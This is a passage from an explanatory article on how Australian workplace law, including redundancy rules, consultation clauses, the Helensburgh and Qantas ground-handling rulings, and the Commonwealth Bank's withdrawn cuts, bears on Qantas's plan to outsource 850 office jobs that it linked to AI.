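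"Operational requirements" is also broad enough to cover new software, a smaller budget or a decision to buy a service from a contractor. Qantas would therefore have little reason to argue about AI in an unfair dismissal case, because it could admit that it cut the jobs only to save money and still satisfy the first condition.

Another rule in the Act applies equally to both explanations. An employer that decides to dismiss 15 or more people for "economic, technological, structural or similar" reasons must tell the unions whose members are affected what those reasons are and give them a chance to consult.

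### Redeployment into contractors' work

The third condition became harder for employers to meet in August 2025, when the High Court decided *Helensburgh Coal v Bartley*. Helensburgh Coal cut the workforce at its mine south of Sydney in 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand, but kept using workers from two contracting firms. Twenty-two of the dismissed miners argued that they could have done some of the contractors' work, and the Commission agreed.

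The company argued that the Commission had no authority to ask whether the company should have staffed the mine differently. The High Court unanimously rejected this. An employer may have to consider redeployment even if it has no vacancy, and the Commission can examine whether it could reasonably have used fewer contractors to free up work for its own employees. Whether that would have been reasonable depends on the circumstances, including the employer's business choices, the terms on which it uses the contractors, and how much training the employee would need.

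The clerk's case looks weaker than the miners'. Accenture's staff are also contractors doing work that she can do, but most of them will be in another country, working for a company that runs the whole process, whereas the miners and the contractors worked at the same mine. Giving her back the invoice work would also come close to cancelling the outsourcing, a decision that the first condition largely leaves to the employer. She would probably have a better case if Qantas or Jetstar were using agency bookkeepers elsewhere in Sydney when it dismissed her. A claim to the work that Accenture does in Australia would fall somewhere between these two cases.

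A different part of the Act may discourage Accenture from hiring the clerk. *Qantas in the High Court*, an analysis by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, explains that when a contractor takes on a client's former employees to do substantially the same work, the client's enterprise agreement can still apply to them. Accenture might then have to employ her under the terms of her Qantas agreement.

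A *Helensburgh* claim could reveal how many contractors the group uses and what they do, but it would be much less likely to reveal why Qantas signed with Accenture. Compensation for unfair dismissal is limited to about half a year's pay, so one clerk's claim would put little financial pressure on the airline.

### What Qantas has to tell the union

The duty to consult is more promising because it requires Qantas to give information. Its detailed wording is in the Fair Work Commission's *Australian Services Union (Qantas Airways Limited) Agreement 12* (2023), which ran to 30 June 2025. Qantas and the ASU signed a replacement in January 2026. Nelson (2025), in *Qantas front-line staff win ‘significant’ pay rise*, reported that employees had accepted the new agreement, which covers around 3,600 ASU members and includes "job security protections". Every enterprise agreement must provide for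 consultation on major change, so the new one also has this duty, but the 2023 wording is only a guide to its terms.

Clause 12 of the 2023 agreement required Qantas to notify the staff and the union, and to start discussions "as early as practicable", once it had made a "definite decision" to introduce a major change likely to have a significant effect on employees. On this wording, the airline could talk to Accenture for months without consulting anybody, as long as it had made no decision, which was its position in August. The ASU could reasonably ask when Qantas made its definite decision, since a long gap before 10 November would be hard to reconcile with "as early as practicable".

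The late start also limits what the two sides can discuss. Xinhua reports that Qantas promised to consult before determining "individual outcomes", which suggests that it regards the deal itself as settled. Clause 12 required Qantas to discuss ways to avert or reduce the harm to employees and to give "prompt consideration" to what they and the union said, but it did not require Qantas to get their agreement.

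The consultation clause required Qantas to provide "all relevant information about the changes", including their nature and expected effects on employees. That could include how many of the 850 roles will go to India, and in which month. But Qantas could withhold confidential information if disclosing it would be against the company's interests. Accenture's price, staffing forecasts and automation targets are the figures most relevant to the dispute over AI, and they might all fall under that exception.

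Clause 54, on compulsory redundancy, was more direct. Once Qantas decided to terminate employees' jobs, it had to notify them of "the terminations and the reasons for them", and also notify the ASU if any of its members were affected. The clause itself had no exception for confidential reasons. But it set no minimum level of detail, so Qantas might have complied with a sentence about restructuring its corporate functions. Still, a written reason given to the union would be a little more useful than a press statement, because the ASU could compare it with what Hudson told staff and investors.

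The same clause required Qantas to look into alternatives before imposing redundancies. These included unpaid leave, part-time work, job sharing, asking for volunteers, and "job swaps", in which an employee whose job is being cut takes the job of a colleague who would rather leave. Qantas had to consider redeployment and swaps where there was "a reasonable skill and location match". A Sydney clerk could cite those words if Qantas offered her only a job in Adelaide.

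Redundancy pay did not depend on why a job was cut either. Under the 2023 terms, an employee received three weeks' pay for each of the first five years and four weeks' pay for each later year, up to 95 weeks for service since October 1996. A clerk with 12 years at Qantas would have received 43 weeks' pay, compared with a statutory minimum of 12 weeks.

Some of the people affected may have none of these rights. The agreement covered airline officers, including clerical staff, at levels 1 to 9 throughout the company. But it covered "senior professionals", who rank above them, only in listed areas such as airports, engineering and freight. The list did not include finance, procurement, human resources or marketing. A senior accountant at Mascot may therefore have had to rely on an award or the general law. If no award covered her and her pay was high enough, she could not have claimed unfair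 dismissal.

If the ASU thinks Qantas is not consulting properly, it can support employees in a dispute, which starts with managers and can go on to the Commission. Under the 2023 agreement, the Commission could conciliate and, if either side asked, make a binding decision. But it could "request, but not compel" witnesses and documents, and it could not issue a "status quo" order to freeze the changes while it heard the case. The most likely result of a successful dispute would be an order to consult again or supply particular information, and by then Qantas might have moved much of the work.

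A union can also sue in the Federal Court for breach of an enterprise agreement. The court can compel a company to produce documents, but it would be examining whether Qantas consulted, so it might give little attention to the reasons for the deal.

### The ground-handling case, where motive mattered

The Transport Workers' Union's lawsuit against Qantas over its ground handlers centred on the airline's reasons for outsourcing their work. In August 2020, during the pandemic, Qantas announced it would outsource about 2,500 ground crew and baggage handling positions. Corrs put the expected saving at about A$100 million a year, or A$40,000 per position. Qantas has published no comparable estimate for the Accenture deal.

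The ground handlers' agreement gave the union the right to bid for the work. The union hired a business consultancy to help and revised its offer several times, but Qantas rejected the bid that November and gave the work to outside contractors.

The union relied on section 340 of the Fair Work Act, which prohibits an employer from harming employees to prevent them from exercising a workplace right. One such right is to take lawful industrial action while bargaining over a new agreement. The ground handlers could not strike in 2020, but Qantas expected that they would be able to in 2021. The union argued that the airline had outsourced the jobs partly to avoid strikes.

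The law helped the union in two ways. Once the union had alleged a prohibited reason, section 361 required Qantas to prove that this had not been one of its reasons. Qantas also could not win just by showing that it had a good reason as well, because one substantial prohibited reason was enough to make it liable.

Qantas said it wanted to reduce operating costs, make more of its costs vary with demand, and avoid capital spending. Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court accepted in 2021 that there were "commercial imperatives". But he was uneasy about the evidence of the executive who had made the decision, and Qantas lost because it could not satisfy him that preventing industrial action had played no part. He did not positively find that it had.

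In the High Court of Australia, Qantas no longer disputed this failure of proof. It argued that section 340 protected only rights that employees already held when the employer acted. The court's summary of its ruling, *Qantas Airways Limited & Anor v Transport Workers Union of Australia* (2023), records that the judges unanimously rejected this argument and held that the section also protects rights that may arise later.

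To work out how much the workers had lost, Justice Lee had to decide in 2024 what Qantas would have done without the unlawful reason. He found that it would have outsourced the jobs lawfully about a year later anyway, which limited the compensation for lost wages. Qantas and the union then agreed on a compensation fund of A$120 million. The A$90 million penalty followed in August 2025, and the court ordered Qantas to pay A$50 million of it to the union.

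That finding about timing is relevant to the 2026 dispute because it answers the same kind of question, namely whether and when Qantas would have moved the jobs without a particular reason. A court can evidently reach a view on this when it has internal documents and can hear executives cross-examined, but it will only consider the question if the answer affects someone's legal rights.

Section 340 may not bring Qantas's reasons to light in the office workers' case. Saving money on wages is lawful, and so is describing an outsourcing deal as an AI transformation. To use the section, the ASU would have to allege that Qantas acted for a prohibited reason, such as weakening the union or avoiding a strike, and it does not appear to have done so. That motive is also less likely than in 2020, because Qantas had only recently concluded an agreement with these workers. It is still possible, since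 the High Court's ruling also covers strikes some years away.

One prohibited reason comes closer to the unions' argument about cheap labour. An employer must not dismiss people because they are entitled to the benefits of an enterprise agreement. The ASU won such a case in 2001, under an earlier statute, against a Melbourne council that had contracted out its home-care services. Courts have since focused more on what was in the decision-maker's mind, which makes these claims harder to win. Corrs also quoted two High Court judges in the Qantas case who said that employers may take the terms of their agreements into account when planning. Wanting lower costs is hard to distinguish from wanting to escape an agreement, but a memo from a Qantas executive about getting away from the ASU's pay rates would hurt the airline more in court than one about AI.

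Corrs advised companies that want to outsource to support every step with "a clear, credible and evidence-based narrative" of what they are doing and why. Qantas has learned at considerable expense that it needs one. It probably documented its reasons for the Accenture deal much more carefully than it did in 2020, so those records may well exist, even if nobody outside the company has a legal right to see them.

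### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

A union recently discredited an employer's AI explanation for job cuts without a court ruling. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission. Union members said calls were in fact increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, before the Commission had ruled, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It admitted that its assessment had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

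The union succeeded because the bank had said that AI was already doing the work. Anyone who sat near the phones could check that claim, and if the bank's own staff still had to answer the calls, the redundancies were not genuine.

| Evidence at the bank | Equivalent at Qantas |
|---|---|
| Calls still reaching staff | Invoices and HR requests that a person still has to handle, before and after the move |
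| Overtime | Overtime and agency staff in the four departments before the move, and the size of Accenture's team afterwards |
| Team leaders answering phones | Hours that Qantas's remaining managers spend correcting or finishing the work |

Suppose the clerk's department receives 10,000 invoices a month in early 2027 and people handle 9,500 of them. Software would then not be the direct reason for her redundancy. But Qantas hasn't said that software is the direct reason, and the redundancy could still be genuine because Accenture could handle all 9,500. The ASU could use the numbers to test Qantas's public statements, but they would help it far less in the Commission than the call figures helped the bank workers' union.

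The figures for 2028 and 2029 would be a better test of Hudson's forecast. But Accenture will hold most of them, and the clerk's former colleagues will no longer be there to say what is happening.

### What has happened since 10 November

Neither Qantas nor the ASU appears to have published an account of any consultation meeting since the announcement. The union also does not appear to have lodged a dispute with the Commission over these cuts, although it threatened to do so within days over the 30 jobs in February. The lack of a dispute is not very surprising, because the first changes are months away and the union would have a stronger complaint once it could show that Qantas had refused to answer particular questions.

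The federal government has not taken a public position on whether AI caused the cuts. A spokesperson told Jose and Chen that new technologies should benefit workers in Australia and that companies should pay to train their staff to use AI. The statement puts no new obligation on Qantas, which had already promised retraining.

On the day of the Qantas announcement, Albanese said the government's planned AI Standards legislation would include mandatory protections and a dedicated regulator. The ACTU mentioned the 850 jobs when it welcomed the plan, but it did not say the legislation would restrict such cuts or require consultation about them.

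The government's earlier descriptions of the plan focused on other matters. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) reported the first announcement in July, which also created an Office of AI. By October the government was consulting on data centres' power and water use, their effects on the electricity grid, and the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (International Business Times, 2026). None of this would govern a contract to process an airline's invoices in India.

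The unions had been asking for wider rules before Qantas announced the cuts. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reported that Melissa Donnelly told a parliamentary committee that existing workplace rules did not adequately protect staff from job losses. She wanted a regulator that could enforce labour protections where employers use AI. *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout* (McNamara, 2026) reported that the ASU had asked the same committee for more openness about the changes employers expect AI to bring.

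The ASU's proposal would address a weakness in the 2023 agreement, which required Qantas to consult only after it had made a firm decision. If employers had to disclose the changes they expected, the clerk might have learned in August what Accenture was proposing. But a duty limited to AI would give companies a new reason to describe a plan as ordinary outsourcing. A duty to disclose any plan to automate, outsource or offshore a large number of jobs would be harder to avoid, and the union would not first have to prove which of the three the company was planning.
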